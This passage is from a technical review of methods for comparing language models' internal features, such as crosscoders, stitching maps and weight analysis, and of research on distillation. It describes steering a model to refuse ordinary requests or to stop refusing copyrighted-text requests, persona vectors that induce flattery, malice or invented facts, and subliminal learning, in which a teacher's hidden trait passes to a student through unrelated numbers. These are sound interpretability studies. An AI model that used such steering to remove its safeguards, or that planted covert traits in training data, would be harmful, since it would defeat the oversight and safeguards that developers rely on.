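For a map from gpt-oss-20b to the DeepSeek model, P is a 2,880 × 4,096 matrix and b is a vector with 4,096 entries. Least squares finds the P and b that minimize the sum of ‖h_A P + b − h_B‖² over all pairs. Such a map can undo any renumbering, rotation or stretching of the coordinates.

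Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted maps in both directions at once and added a penalty when mapping an activation there and back didn't return the original. To test the maps, they ran the first part of one model, mapped the activation into a second model, and ran the rest of the second model from there. The score was again the average of −ln p, here for the actual next token, so lower is better. Gemma 2 9B scores 2.36 by itself and 3.28 when run from the mapped activations of Gemma 2 2B. In the opposite direction, the 2B model's score worsens only from 2.52 to 2.73.

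The 3.28 is worse than the small model's own 2.52, so the small model's activations contained enough information for better predictions. Some of that information was lost in the map or in how the larger model's later layers used the mapped activations. Steering results were also mixed. Chen, Merullo and colleagues mapped vectors that make Gemma 2 2B answer in another language into the 9B model, where they worked well for some languages and poorly for others.

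These were favourable conditions, because each pair came from one family and had the same training data. A map between gpt-oss-20b and a Qwen-based model also has to account for differences in developer, training data and tokenizer. Least squares gives most weight to patterns that are large and frequent in the activations, so errors on a rare concept add little to the total error. If a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, as many interpretability researchers assume, one matrix may not be able to map them all correctly. A direction for refusing to quote song lyrics could therefore transfer badly even if the other model has a good counterpart.

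### How a crosscoder compares two models

A stitching map gives no list of concepts that differ. A crosscoder does, by learning one sparse dictionary for both models. For each pair of activations, it computes a single set of coefficients f and uses them in two reconstructions:

ĥ_A = b_A + f₁d₁ᴬ + f₂d₂ᴬ + …

ĥ_B = b_B + f₁d₁ᴮ + f₂d₂ᴮ + …

Each feature thus has one coefficient but two decoder vectors, one in each model's space. The two vectors can have different numbers of entries, so the models' widths need not match. Training adjusts the dictionary to make both reconstructions accurate while keeping nearly all coefficients at zero.

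If a feature helps reconstruct model A and is useless for model B, its vector in B should be short. Researchers measure this with the relative decoder norm,

R = ‖dᴬ‖ / (‖dᴬ‖ + ‖dᴮ‖)

where ‖d‖ is the length of the vector. A feature with lengths 0.9 in A and 0.1 in B has an R of 0.9. Values near 1 suggest that the feature is exclusive to A, values near 0 that it is exclusive to B, and values around 0.5 that both models share it.

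The training objective favours shared features. Suppose the crosscoder may use only 200 features per token, and that a useful feature removes one unit of reconstruction error from each model that has the concept. A shared feature then removes two units and an exclusive feature removes one, though each takes one of the 200 places. The dictionary therefore fills up with shared features first and may have no room for exclusive ones. When Jiralerspong and Bricken trained an ordinary crosscoder on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, even the 500 features that leaned most towards Llama had an average R of only 0.89, and the 500 that leaned most towards Qwen averaged 0.17.

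### Features that look new but are not

The opposite error also occurs, and Minder and colleagues demonstrated it on Gemma 2 2B, where the true base checkpoint is available. The original crosscoder keeps its coefficients sparse with an L1 penalty, which adds to the loss, for every feature,

λ · f · (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. It can make a feature look exclusive to the chat model ("chat-only") in two ways.

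One is shrinkage. In an invented example, a feature with f = 1 has a true contribution of length 1.0 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model. For a true length a, training minimizes (a − x)² + λx over the learned length x, which gives x = a − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.6, the chat vector shrinks from 1.0 to 0.7 and the base vector from 0.3 to 0. The relative norm, with the chat model as A, is then exactly 1, although the true lengths would give 0.77. The base model's share of the concept becomes part of the reconstruction error.

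The crosscoder can also split a concept that both models have into a chat-only feature and a base-only feature, which is called decoupling. The penalty is f · (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖) for a single shared feature and f · ‖d_base‖ + f · ‖d_chat‖ for two separate ones. These are equal, so the penalty does not favor the shared feature, which is the correct description. Minder and colleagues found pairs of chat-only and base-only features whose vectors pointed in exactly the same direction.

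Latent Scaling tests how often the crosscoder wrongly labels features as chat-only. For each feature with that label, it fits a multiplier β so that β · f · d_chat explains as much as possible of the base model's activations. It fits β separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder reconstructed and the part it missed, then divides each β by the corresponding value for the chat model. A ratio near zero means that the base model lacks the feature. By this test, most of the 3,176 features labeled chat-only in the L1 crosscoder were not specific to the chat model.

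A different sparsity rule, BatchTopK, largely removed the problem. It has no penalty on vector length and keeps only the strongest coefficients in each batch of text, so splitting a concept in two uses up two places instead of one. Most of the chat-only features that remained passed the test. They also had more effect on behaviour. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest relative norms and split them into two halves by norm. They added each half to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. The higher-norm half closed 50 per cent of the gap to the chat model's predictions over the first few tokens of a reply, and the other half closed 6 per cent. In the L1 crosscoder, the lower-ranked half closed more of the gap over those tokens than the higher-ranked half.

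Latent Scaling relies on the coordinate system that a base model shares with its assistant. With unrelated models, dᴬ may not even have the right number of entries to compare with h_B. The same problem rules out other checks.

 

*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) uses the angle between a shared feature's vectors in the base and trained models to judge whether training changed the feature's direction, but that angle has no meaning between unrelated models.

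### Reserving room for differences

The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC) of Jiralerspong and Bricken, published in February 2026, counters the preference for shared features by dividing the dictionary into three parts before training. In their main experiments, it has 131,072 features, of which 5 per cent belong to model A, 5 per cent to model B and 90 per cent to both. The loss is

L = ‖h_A − ĥ_A‖² + ‖h_B − ĥ_B‖² + α · L_aux

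where ĥ_A uses only A's features and the shared ones, and ĥ_B only B's features and the shared ones. The last term, with α = 0.03, brings features that have stopped being active back into use. Errors in reconstructing B have no influence on A's features, so training has no reason to turn them into shared ones.

Each DFC was trained on 100 million pairs of activations from the two models' middle layers, half from web text and half from recorded chatbot conversations. Training used BatchTopK, which avoids the L1 penalty, with an average of 200 active features per token.

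With real models, nobody knows which concepts are exclusive to one model, so Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the method on artificial data. They generated 2,048 random vectors to serve as concepts and made 2.5 per cent of them exclusive to each of two imaginary models. Each activation was a sum of a few concepts plus noise, and a random linear map and shift distorted the concepts in the second model. After training on 800 million pairs of activations, the DFC had recovered more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder, especially when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts. But it usually also had a higher false-positive rate. Some features in its exclusive parts matched shared concepts, and others matched no concept.

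Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this tradeoff because safety auditors can discard a false alarm but can't examine a difference that was never found. However, the artificial test may understate how common false alarms are in real models, because every shared concept in the test has an exact linear counterpart in the other model. Real networks may represent the same concept in ways that no linear map connects.

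The fixed partition also means that R is no longer a measurement. In a DFC, R is exactly 1 for each of A's features because the design sets the other vector to zero. The number of exclusive features, about 6,550 per model, is also set in advance. Training a DFC on a model and a rotated copy of itself could give an estimate of the false alarms, since every exclusive feature would be an error. Jiralerspong and Bricken do not report such a control.

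The researchers did check whether the shared part of the dictionary aligns Llama with Qwen. Without using the crosscoder, they had found three "persona vectors" in Llama, directions that make it sycophantic, evil or prone to hallucinate. For each one, they picked the ten shared features whose Llama vectors were closest to it in direction and averaged those features' Qwen vectors, giving closer matches more weight. Adding the resulting vector to Qwen's activations produced flattery, malice or invented Nobel laureates, much as the persona vector did in Llama.

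No single feature already matched a persona (the highest cosine was 0.38), so the transfer is good evidence that the shared features correspond across the two models. But the evidence consists of example replies without a success rate, and it covers only the shared features of one pair of models. It doesn't show that the features in the exclusive parts have no counterpart in the other model.

### The exclusivity score

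To test whether a feature was exclusive to one model, Jiralerspong and Bricken mapped its vector into the other model with a stitching map trained separately from the crosscoder. They then steered both models at strengths from 0 to 10 on three open prompts, such as "Tell me something", and Claude 4.1 Opus rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating, so 5 means the effect did not transfer at all. The DFC's exclusive features scored 5 more often than those of the ordinary crosscoder.

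The maximum score can mean little, since a random sample of features that received it includes topics both models can presumably discuss. Llama's features include descriptions of hiking trails and severe winter weather, and Qwen's include leap-year calculations and terms from Django, a framework for building websites. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore claim only a difference in representation, meaning that one model has a direction for the concept with no direct linear counterpart in the other.

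Even that narrower conclusion depends on the stitching map. If the map distorts a direction, the feature gets a high score whether or not the other model has a counterpart. The published formula may make this worse, because it adds the map's constant b to every feature vector. Predicting a whole activation requires the constant, but a direction is a difference between activations, so the constant cancels out. Chen, Merullo and colleagues leave it out when they transfer directions for steering. If the experiments followed the published formula, every translated vector contained the same extra component, which could make unrelated features affect the second model in the same way.

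The published examples are consistent with this. In three of the five, strong steering with a translated vector made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user", although the original features concerned floating islands, question-and-answer dialogue and legal language. However, any strong steering may make Qwen do this. Mapping the vectors again without b would show which explanation is right.

### What separates gpt-oss-20b from a Qwen-based model

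The comparison of gpt-oss-20b with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B is the most relevant here, because OpenAI has released no base for gpt-oss-20b. The DFC assigned 6,533 features to gpt-oss-20b alone. Of these, 5,455 were active and had descriptions accurate enough for a language model to recognize matching texts. Claude 4.1 Opus flagged 276 as potentially important. Jiralerspong and Bricken steered with features from this shortlist and reported two with clear effects, one for the model's identity as ChatGPT and one for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text.

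The copyright feature is the more interesting of the two because Jiralerspong and Bricken did not know about this difference in behaviour beforehand. It is most active on text in which an AI declines to reproduce song lyrics or other creative works. The conversations in the training data predate gpt-oss-20b, so the refusals in them came from other chatbots. The feature's activity on this text therefore shows only that gpt-oss-20b represents such refusals when it reads them. Steering is needed to show that the feature also affects the model's own refusals.

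They first subtracted the feature while the model answered 30 requests for protected material, such as the opening of a Harry Potter novel or lines from a Taylor Swift song. Claude 4.1 Opus rated each reply for refusal and coherence. Refusals fell as the subtraction grew stronger, but coherence also fell sharply, and the model mostly invented text instead of reciting the original. They then steered in both directions on 30 harmless questions. Adding the feature made the model refuse wrongly, once declining to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich because of copyright concerns.

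Adding the feature gives the stronger evidence. At 0.8 times its highest natural activation, it affected the model's written reasoning. When asked how photosynthesis works, the model wrote about whether an explanation might be copyrighted, concluded that it could give one, and answered correctly. General damage to the network would be unlikely to introduce a specific concern about copyright into otherwise coherent reasoning.

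Subtracting the feature is harder to interpret. The published examples use a strength of −4, which subtracts four times the feature's highest activation in the training data. At that strength, a model may refuse less because it no longer works properly. Both published replies lack the reasoning section in which the unsteered model identifies the text as copyrighted and decides to refuse, so the steering may have suppressed that whole step rather than a rule about copyright in particular. In one of the two, the model offered to write something in J. K. Rowling's style instead of attempting the requested text. A fairer test would subtract a random direction of equal size, and would check whether refusals of dangerous requests unrelated to copyright also disappear.

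The evidence that the feature is exclusive to gpt-oss-20b is weaker than the evidence that it affects refusals. The feature has the maximum exclusivity score, but so does the hiking-trail feature in Llama. Steering the DeepSeek model with a corresponding vector had almost no effect. The result for subtraction is uninformative because, according to Jiralerspong and Bricken, only gpt-oss-20b refuses requests on copyright grounds, so the DeepSeek model had few such refusals to lose. Adding the vector would also have no effect if it was badly translated. The models do behave differently, but this doesn't show that the DeepSeek model has no representation of copyright refusals.

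The false alarms expected from the artificial test also seem to occur in this pair. Features for jailbreaking prompts, sexual content, violence and hacking appear in both models' exclusive parts, although both models refuse similar requests on these subjects. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that the two models may implement the same behaviour by different means, or that the alignment failed. They say that most exclusive features don't capture a meaningful difference in behaviour, and recommend using the method to find candidates, which other tests must then confirm.

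They also did not repeat the training for this pair. They did repeat it for Llama and Qwen, and the features found varied between runs. Across three runs with 5 per cent partitions, a feature for alignment with the positions of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) appeared in Qwen's part all three times, one for American exceptionalism appeared in Llama's part twice, and one about the Falun Gong movement appeared in Qwen's part once. It is unknown whether a second run on gpt-oss-20b would find the copyright feature again.

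If it did not, the steering results would still be valid because they concern the vector itself, but a feature's absence from one run would be weak evidence about the model.

### Where an exclusive feature comes from

If the copyright feature is real and the DeepSeek model has nothing like it, either post-training or pretraining could explain the difference. Post-training is the more obvious explanation, because the unsteered model's reasoning includes a reference to a policy that requires it to refuse, and web text contains little reasoning of that kind. But if OpenAI's pretraining corpus contained many chatbot refusals, the base model may already have had a direction for them, and post-training may only have made the model act on it. Chen, Ying and colleagues found something similar for sycophancy in Llama, where post-training amplified a mechanism that existed in the base model.

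Differences in architecture could also explain an exclusive feature. The activation vectors of gpt-oss-20b have fewer entries than those of Qwen3-8B, and its layers route tokens to experts, whereas Qwen3-8B is dense. One model may therefore represent a concept with a single direction while the other uses several. The DFC would then classify a feature as exclusive even if both developers had used identical data and post-training.

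As with the probe scores discussed earlier, comparing two finished models cannot separate these explanations. Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about where their features come from. Additional comparisons could narrow the possibilities:

| Added comparison | What it could show | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| A third assistant with another architecture that also refuses to quote lyrics | If it shares the feature, the architecture of gpt-oss-20b is not necessary for it | Pretraining or post-training |
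| The larger gpt-oss-120b | If the feature recurs, it is not an accident of one model | All three origins, since the developer and much of the training are the same |
| The public base of Qwen3-8B | What later training changed on the DeepSeek side | The history of gpt-oss-20b |
| Another assistant made from gpt-oss-20b's own base | If only one of the two has the feature, the difference comes from post-training | Whether the base had it; the comparison also requires a base that OpenAI has not released |

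A third model can provide evidence about whether a feature comes from pretraining, but that evidence may be ambiguous. Jiralerspong and Bricken found a CCP-alignment feature in Qwen3-8B when they compared it with Llama, and again in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B when they compared that model with gpt-oss-20b. The two Chinese models share a pretrained ancestor but had different post-training, so the feature may come from pretraining. However, Alibaba and DeepSeek could each have trained their models to give similar answers on Chinese politics. In this case, researchers can test for a pretraining origin directly by looking for the feature in the Qwen3-8B base model, which is public.

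When the base model is known, researchers can compare kinds of post-training. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) trains crosscoders on a base model paired with a version tuned by supervised fine-tuning or by reinforcement learning. Both versions share a base, so differences between their features can't come from pretraining. gpt-oss-20b has no public base model to use in such a comparison.

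The most useful experiment available may therefore be on models that have public bases, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Jiralerspong and Bricken have already listed the features exclusive to each of these two. For each of Llama's exclusive features, a researcher could run the Llama base on the same texts and apply Latent Scaling. Doing the same for Qwen would show what share of all the exclusive features was already present before post-training.

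If the bases lacked nine out of ten exclusive features about refusal, it would be a reasonable bet that the copyright feature came from post-training, but this would still be uncertain because gpt-oss-20b differs from both models in architecture and training. If the bases already had half of them, the DFC result would provide almost no evidence about origin. The test can also miss a concept that the base represents along a different direction, as Du and colleagues found for refusal in Gemma. Minder and colleagues point out that, even with the true base, a crosscoder can't distinguish a feature that chat training created from an older one that now activates on different text.

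## Distilled models: comparing the student with its starting point and its teacher

Outsiders can often download both the checkpoint a distilled model was trained from and the teacher whose text or probabilities it learned from. For DeepSeek's six R1 distilled models, the starting checkpoints and R1's weights are all public. Researchers can therefore use these models to test what they can learn from comparing a student with each, and what they lose when one is missing.

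### How a student learns from a teacher

Developers use the word "distillation" for several procedures, and the meaning of "before" depends on which one they used.

A developer can pretrain the student to match the teacher's probabilities, as Google did with Gemma 3. For example, a text might continue with "mat", where the teacher gives "mat" a probability of 0.6, "floor" 0.3 and "sofa" 0.1. If p is the student's probability, the ordinary pretraining loss is −ln p(mat). The distillation loss is −(0.6 ln p(mat) + 0.3 ln p(floor) + 0.1 ln p(sofa)), which is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The student starts from random weights, so it has no earlier checkpoint with representations worth subtracting. To isolate the teacher's influence, a researcher would need a second model with the same architecture, initial weights and training text, trained without the teacher.

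A developer can also fine-tune an existing model on the teacher's outputs, as was done for the R1 students. Here "before" means the checkpoint where fine-tuning began, which may already be a distilled model. In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities*, Chaganti (2026) trained Qwen3-0.6B on the outputs of R1's 8-billion-parameter Llama student. Chaganti notes that Qwen3-0.6B was itself distilled, so subtracting that checkpoint would remove the influence of its earlier teacher.

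In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores it. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, describe a version in which the teacher computes its own next-token probabilities at every position of the student's text. Training then reduces

KL(p_S ‖ p_T) = Σ p_S(v) · ln(p_S(v) / p_T(v))

where the sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary. The result is zero when student and teacher agree. "Before" is again the checkpoint where this training began, which may be an unreleased snapshot from the middle of post-training. The training text also depends on that checkpoint, because the student wrote it. Someone who has the teacher and the prompts but not the starting checkpoint can't regenerate the data.

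### Three comparisons for one student

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B started as Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a base model that Alibaba had trained for mathematics. Alibaba made its own assistant, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, from the same base. A researcher can compare DeepSeek's student with its starting point, its teacher or Alibaba's assistant.

| Student compared with | Question | What the answer mixes together |
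|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the starting point | What did fine-tuning on R1's text change? | Reasoning style, chat format and the subject matter of the text |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, the sibling | How do the results of two kinds of post-training differ? | The change made by DeepSeek and the change made by Alibaba |
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | How closely does the student resemble R1? | What the student learned from R1 and what the two already had in common |

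Only a comparison with the starting point measures how distillation changed the student. Comparing the student with its sibling, or with any other assistant made from the same base, shows how the two models' changes differ. The student, sibling and starting point probably share a coordinate system, so a researcher can subtract one model's activations from another's. The teacher, R1, has 671 billion parameters and comes from a different base model, so comparing its activations with the student's requires a learned map or a crosscoder. Both methods have the problems described in the last section, and most comparisons with the teacher use outputs instead.

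### Comparing the weights with the starting point

He and Cao (2026), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, compared the weights of these models directly, which requires no prompts and therefore no chat template. They used singular value decomposition, which writes a weight matrix as

W = U Σ Vᵀ

The columns of V are directions in the matrix's input, and those of U are directions in its output. The diagonal matrix Σ contains the singular values, which are the factors by which the matrix stretches each input direction when mapping it to the matching output direction.

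For every matrix in every layer, He and Cao divided each singular value of the finished model by the corresponding value in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. In both the instruct model and the R1 student, the ratios were nearly uniform across the main singular values and across layers. For example, if the base values were 10, 5 and 2, the new ones might be 10.2, 5.1 and 2.04. The one exception was W_O, the matrix through which attention writes its results to the residual stream. In the R1 student, its ratios were clearly higher than those of the other matrices. He and Cao report the same for all the reasoning models they examined, but not for the instruct models. As a control, they used Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has the same architecture but different pretraining data, and found no regular pattern in the ratios.

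The left and right singular vectors of each matrix had rotated in nearly the same way. He and Cao conclude that post-training rotates and rescales a structure formed during pretraining, and that instruction tuning and distillation have essentially equivalent effects on the parameters.

Much of this regularity could come from the small size of the changes. Adding a matrix E to W can't move any singular value by more than the largest singular value of E. If fine-tuning adds little, all the large singular values keep ratios near 1, and only the smallest can change much in relative terms, which is where He and Cao saw fluctuations. Small changes can also explain the matched rotations. For example, adding 0.01 to the upper right corner of a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0.9 changes the singular values by less than 0.03 per cent, but turns the left singular vectors by 2.7 degrees and the right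 ones by 3.0. A small edit mostly mixes vectors whose singular values are close together, and it mixes the left and right ones by similar amounts, regardless of the edit's purpose.

The control doesn't rule this out, since different pretraining probably produces larger differences than fine-tuning does. A better control would add random changes to the base, equal in size to the real ones, and check whether the same patterns appear. Until someone runs that control, the W_O result is more informative because it separates two kinds of post-training that started from the same weights, though it doesn't show which concepts changed.

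Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, kept the starting point fixed and varied the teacher. They trained three small instruct models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns a small matrix to add to them. That matrix is the change, so no subtraction is needed. Each teacher was a blend of two models. For one of the three pairs, they mixed the weights of R1's 1.5B student with those of its instruct sibling in six proportions, producing teachers that ranged from reasoning at length to answering briefly. All the teachers solved the same mathematics problems.

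For each pair of teachers, the directions of the students' weight changes shifted most at the proportion where the teacher stopped writing out its thinking. Solutions also shortened most at that proportion, so the shift alone can't show whether the directions reflect thinking or length. Kim and colleagues then removed the directions that students of the "thinking" teachers shared. The frequency of words such as "wait" early in an answer fell from 10–16 per 1,000 words to 0.07–1.3. But for most combinations of teacher pair and student, removing random directions with as much of the update's energy often reduced these words nearly as much, so the evidence that the shared directions store the behaviour is uneven.

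### New features in the R1 students

In *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, Baek and Tegmark (2025) looked for changes in concepts by training crosscoders on R1's 1.5B, 7B and 14B Qwen students, each paired with its base. The crosscoders had 32,768 features and were trained on 400 million tokens, half from a dataset of R1's reasoning and half from general text.

Most features had vectors of about equal length in both models. The features whose vectors were longest in the student relative to the other model included one for self-correction, often active at the word "Wait", and one for checking a calculation. On average, the student's vectors were longest relative to the other model's in the 14B pair, which Baek and Tegmark take as a sign that larger students may develop more features of their own.

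They tested whether such features matter by setting them to zero at words typical of reasoning, such as "Wait" and "Therefore". The student's score for the word dropped, while the base model's hardly changed. But they had selected features whose vectors were longer in the student. Zeroing a feature removes its coefficient times its vector, so the intervention was larger in the student, and part of the contrast would appear even if both models used the features in the same way. Their crosscoder also used the kind of penalty that Minder and colleagues found to create features that falsely appear exclusive to one model.

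Steering gives stronger evidence that the features affect the student. Adding one feature's vector made a student reason at extreme length about "What is 5-1?", and adding another made it reason more briefly. This shows what the features do in the student, but not that distillation created them. Baek and Tegmark report that manipulating the relevant features did not make the base model correct itself more, which suggests that the base model lacked a usable version of them.

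According to Kim and colleagues, Ward and colleagues (2025) found that distillation can repurpose directions the base already has, while Venhoff and colleagues (2026) found that it can implant new mechanisms. Kim and colleagues also cite a finding that inserting a few cue words into text that contains no reasoning activates many supposed reasoning features. A feature that responds to "Wait" is an obvious one to test this way.

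### What an instruct baseline controls and hides

In *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared the R1 students with instruct models instead of base models. They tested whether a student reasons longest on the problems that take people longest. Their 14 models were R1, DeepSeek-V3, the six R1 students, and an instruct model of the same family and size for each student. They correlated the logarithm of the number of tokens a model used with the logarithm of human response times on six sets of reasoning problems.

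The average correlation was 0.64 for R1, 0.53 for the instruct models and 0.34 for the students. Hu and colleagues conclude that distillation replaced the students' efficient behavior and left them imitating only the length of R1's reasoning.

Hu and colleagues deliberately used instruct models as baselines. A base model may not follow the instruction to solve a problem, so comparing it with a distilled model would mix the effects of learning to reason at length with those of learning to respond at all. The drawback is that the baseline, which they call "pre-distillation", is usually not the model the student started from. Only the 70B student started from its instruct baseline. The other five started from base models, and their baselines are instruct models trained from those same base models.

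Suppose that for one of these five, the student scores 0.34 and the sibling 0.53. If their common base would have scored 0.50, distillation lowered the score by 0.16. If the base would have scored 0.30, distillation raised it by 0.04, and the sibling is ahead because Alibaba's or Meta's post-training raised it by 0.23. Distillation damaged something the model already had only in the first case. The data support a narrower claim, that the students ended up less similar to people on this measure than models with conventional post-training did.

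Separately, the mechanism Hu and colleagues propose can't explain the fall in correlation from 0.53 to 0.34. They divided each model's average token count by its accuracy and found that the students' values were about 2.44 times those of their baselines. They infer that students inflate their answers by this factor regardless of difficulty. But multiplying every token count by 2.44 adds the same constant to every logarithm, which leaves the correlation unchanged. The students must have lengthened some answers much more than others, in a pattern that fits human response times less well.

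The study's "representational similarity analysis" compares patterns of token counts across problems, not activations. By this measure, the students resembled R1 slightly less than the instruct models did (0.32 against 0.39, p = 0.09), so training on a teacher's text evidently doesn't guarantee that a student will distribute its tokens across problems as the teacher does. The study can't show whether reinforcement learning would have done better in models of this size, because the only R1 in the comparison is about ten times as large as the largest student.

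### Tracing individual sentences

In *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) compared a distilled model with both its starting point and its teacher. They split the distilled model's answer to a question into sentences, then recorded the probability that each of the three models assigned to the next sentence given the same preceding text. Because tokenizers may differ, they scored each sentence by the geometric mean of its token probabilities, exp(mean(ln p)).

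If all three scores are close, the sentence counts as shared. Otherwise, it counts as a teacher sentence if the teacher's score is well above the original model's, and as a student sentence if the teacher's score is well below. The remaining sentences count as boosted, meaning that the teacher and original model roughly agree but distillation has changed the probability, usually upwards.

An invented example shows how much the comparison depends on the original model. The teacher scores 0.60 and the distilled model scores 0.65. A difference of up to 0.10 counts as small, and one above 0.20 counts as large.

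| Original model's score | Class of the sentence |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | Teacher |
| 0.45 | Boosted |
| 0.62 | Shared |
| 0.85 | Student |

The teacher and the distilled model are identical in all four rows, so no one could tell which row is true without the original model.

Liu and colleagues applied the method to R1's 7B Qwen student, LIMO-v2 (trained on several teachers' reasoning) and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which Jiralerspong and Bricken compared with gpt-oss-20b. The models answered each mathematics competition question 16 times and each graduate-level science question 8 times. On average, teacher and boosted sentences together made up more than 70 per cent of sentences at each position. Teacher sentences were most common near the beginning, and boosted ones soon became frequent.

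Liu and colleagues attribute the early teacher sentences to R1's tendency to analyse the question and plan first, and to the original model's inability to produce the marker that opens a reasoning section. The method may also contribute to the pattern. By the tenth sentence, the original model has been given nine sentences in the distilled model's style, and language models tend to continue in the style of the preceding text. Its score for the tenth sentence could therefore be higher than if it were writing alone, and some sentences that the student learned from its teacher would count as boosted.

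In LIMO-v2, boosted sentences were more common in the later parts of correct answers than of incorrect ones, but in the two smaller DeepSeek models they were more common in incorrect answers. Liu and colleagues infer that distillation also activates unhelpful habits of the original model. Sentence probabilities can't show whether such a habit has the same internal representation as before distillation.

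### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also acquire a trait from its teacher that a reader of the training text would never notice. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes their main experiment, in which a model instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on those numbers, then also preferred owls. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

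Cloud and colleagues explain the effect by the starting weights that teacher and student share. In a simplified version of their argument, the teacher's weights are θ₀ + Δ, where θ₀ is the shared starting point and Δ is small. Adding Δ shifts the teacher's outputs by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. A student that starts at θ₀ and fits those outputs by least squares takes a first step of ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the learning rate. The inner product of this step with Δ is η‖JΔ‖², which is never negative, so the student's first step can't lead away from the teacher's change, whatever the prompts are about. This is not guaranteed for a student with other starting weights, because its J is different.

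Blank and colleagues looked for the effect in the activations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4b-it. They computed a teacher vector, the average shift in activations that an instruction such as "You love cats" causes. They also computed a student vector, the student's average activation minus the starting model's on the same prompts. The two vectors became more aligned during training, while the cosine stayed at about 0.1 for students of a neutral teacher. When they removed the teacher vector while the teacher was writing its numbers, the students acquired almost none of the trait.

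The student vector is the paired difference d(x) averaged over prompts, so computing it requires the starting model. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies acquired traits without access to the distillation data, but it also needs the base model to compute the word directions that it compares with the student's weight update. A researcher with only the finished student could observe the preference for owls but could not trace it with either method.

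Researchers dispute whether transmission requires a shared starting point. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that it does, because only networks that started out alike would connect the same meaningless pattern to the same preference. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports a result consistent with this. Teachers skilled at counting letters passed some of the skill to a copy of the same Qwen model through answers to general instructions, but a Nemotron student scored about the same as a control trained on an ordinary teacher's answers (9.5 per cent against 9.3 per cent).

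Tang and colleagues nevertheless found transmission between models that don't share a starting point. They trained many small students on numbers generated by teachers with a favourite animal, then counted the students that gave this animal a higher probability than any control student. Among Pythia models with 160 million parameters, 97 per cent of students that shared the teacher's starting model met this criterion, with a median rise of 35.3 percentage points over their matched controls. When the initial weights and the order of the pretraining data both differed, 19 per cent met it, with a median rise of 0.8 points. Transmission also occurred between Pythia and OLMo models, which have different architectures.

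A student can pick up a teacher's trait without sharing its starting point, but a shared starting point makes a large difference when the student learns from Pythia-generated numbers. It matters less in on-policy distillation, where the student sees the teacher's full probabilities. In that setting, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and in 13 of the 30, the teacher built from a different model passed on more of the preference than a teacher built from the student's own base. Inheriting a teacher's trait is therefore poor evidence that the student started from the same model. These experiments used mostly small models and simple preferences, and the strongest transfers through numbers between different Pythia models often came after training long enough to damage the student's general language ability.

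### When the teacher is undisclosed

For many models, outsiders don't know whether there was a teacher at all. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, try to identify it from a list of candidates. Each candidate answers the same questions. The researchers then measure how well the suspected student predicts each answer, compared with a reference model R, ideally an earlier checkpoint of the student:

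score = −(ℓ_student − ℓ_R)

Here ℓ is the average of −ln p over the answer's tokens. Suppose candidate A's answers have an ℓ of 0.9 under the student and 1.5 under the reference, while candidate B's have 0.6 under the student and 0.7 under the reference. The student predicts B's answers better, but only because B's text is easy to predict. Subtracting the student's ℓ from the reference's gives A a score of 0.6 and B a score of 0.1, so A is the more likely teacher.

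The method almost always identified the correct teacher for 19 students that Rawat and colleagues distilled themselves, and in one test, training on only 32 examples left a recognizable trace. They then tested seven public models whose teacher was known to be R1 (the six DeepSeek students and s1.1-32B). The method picked R1 from ten candidates for all seven.

Accuracy fell to zero when the method used only R1's final answers, without its reasoning. Guessing would have been right one time in ten, so the other candidates' text must have looked systematically more like the students' training data than R1's answers did. The method is therefore least reliable for closed reasoning models, whose developers usually show users only the answer or a summary of the reasoning. This is a serious limitation because these teachers are also the hardest to identify by other means.

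Picking the best candidate also assumes that the true teacher is on the list. Rawat and colleagues therefore added a test of whether the top candidate is far enough ahead of the others to count as evidence of distillation. When they tuned the threshold for each R1-taught model on the others, the test detected R1 in six of the seven and never wrongly named another model as the teacher when they removed R1 from the list. With a threshold tuned on their own student models, the test was right in only 15 of 28 real-world cases.

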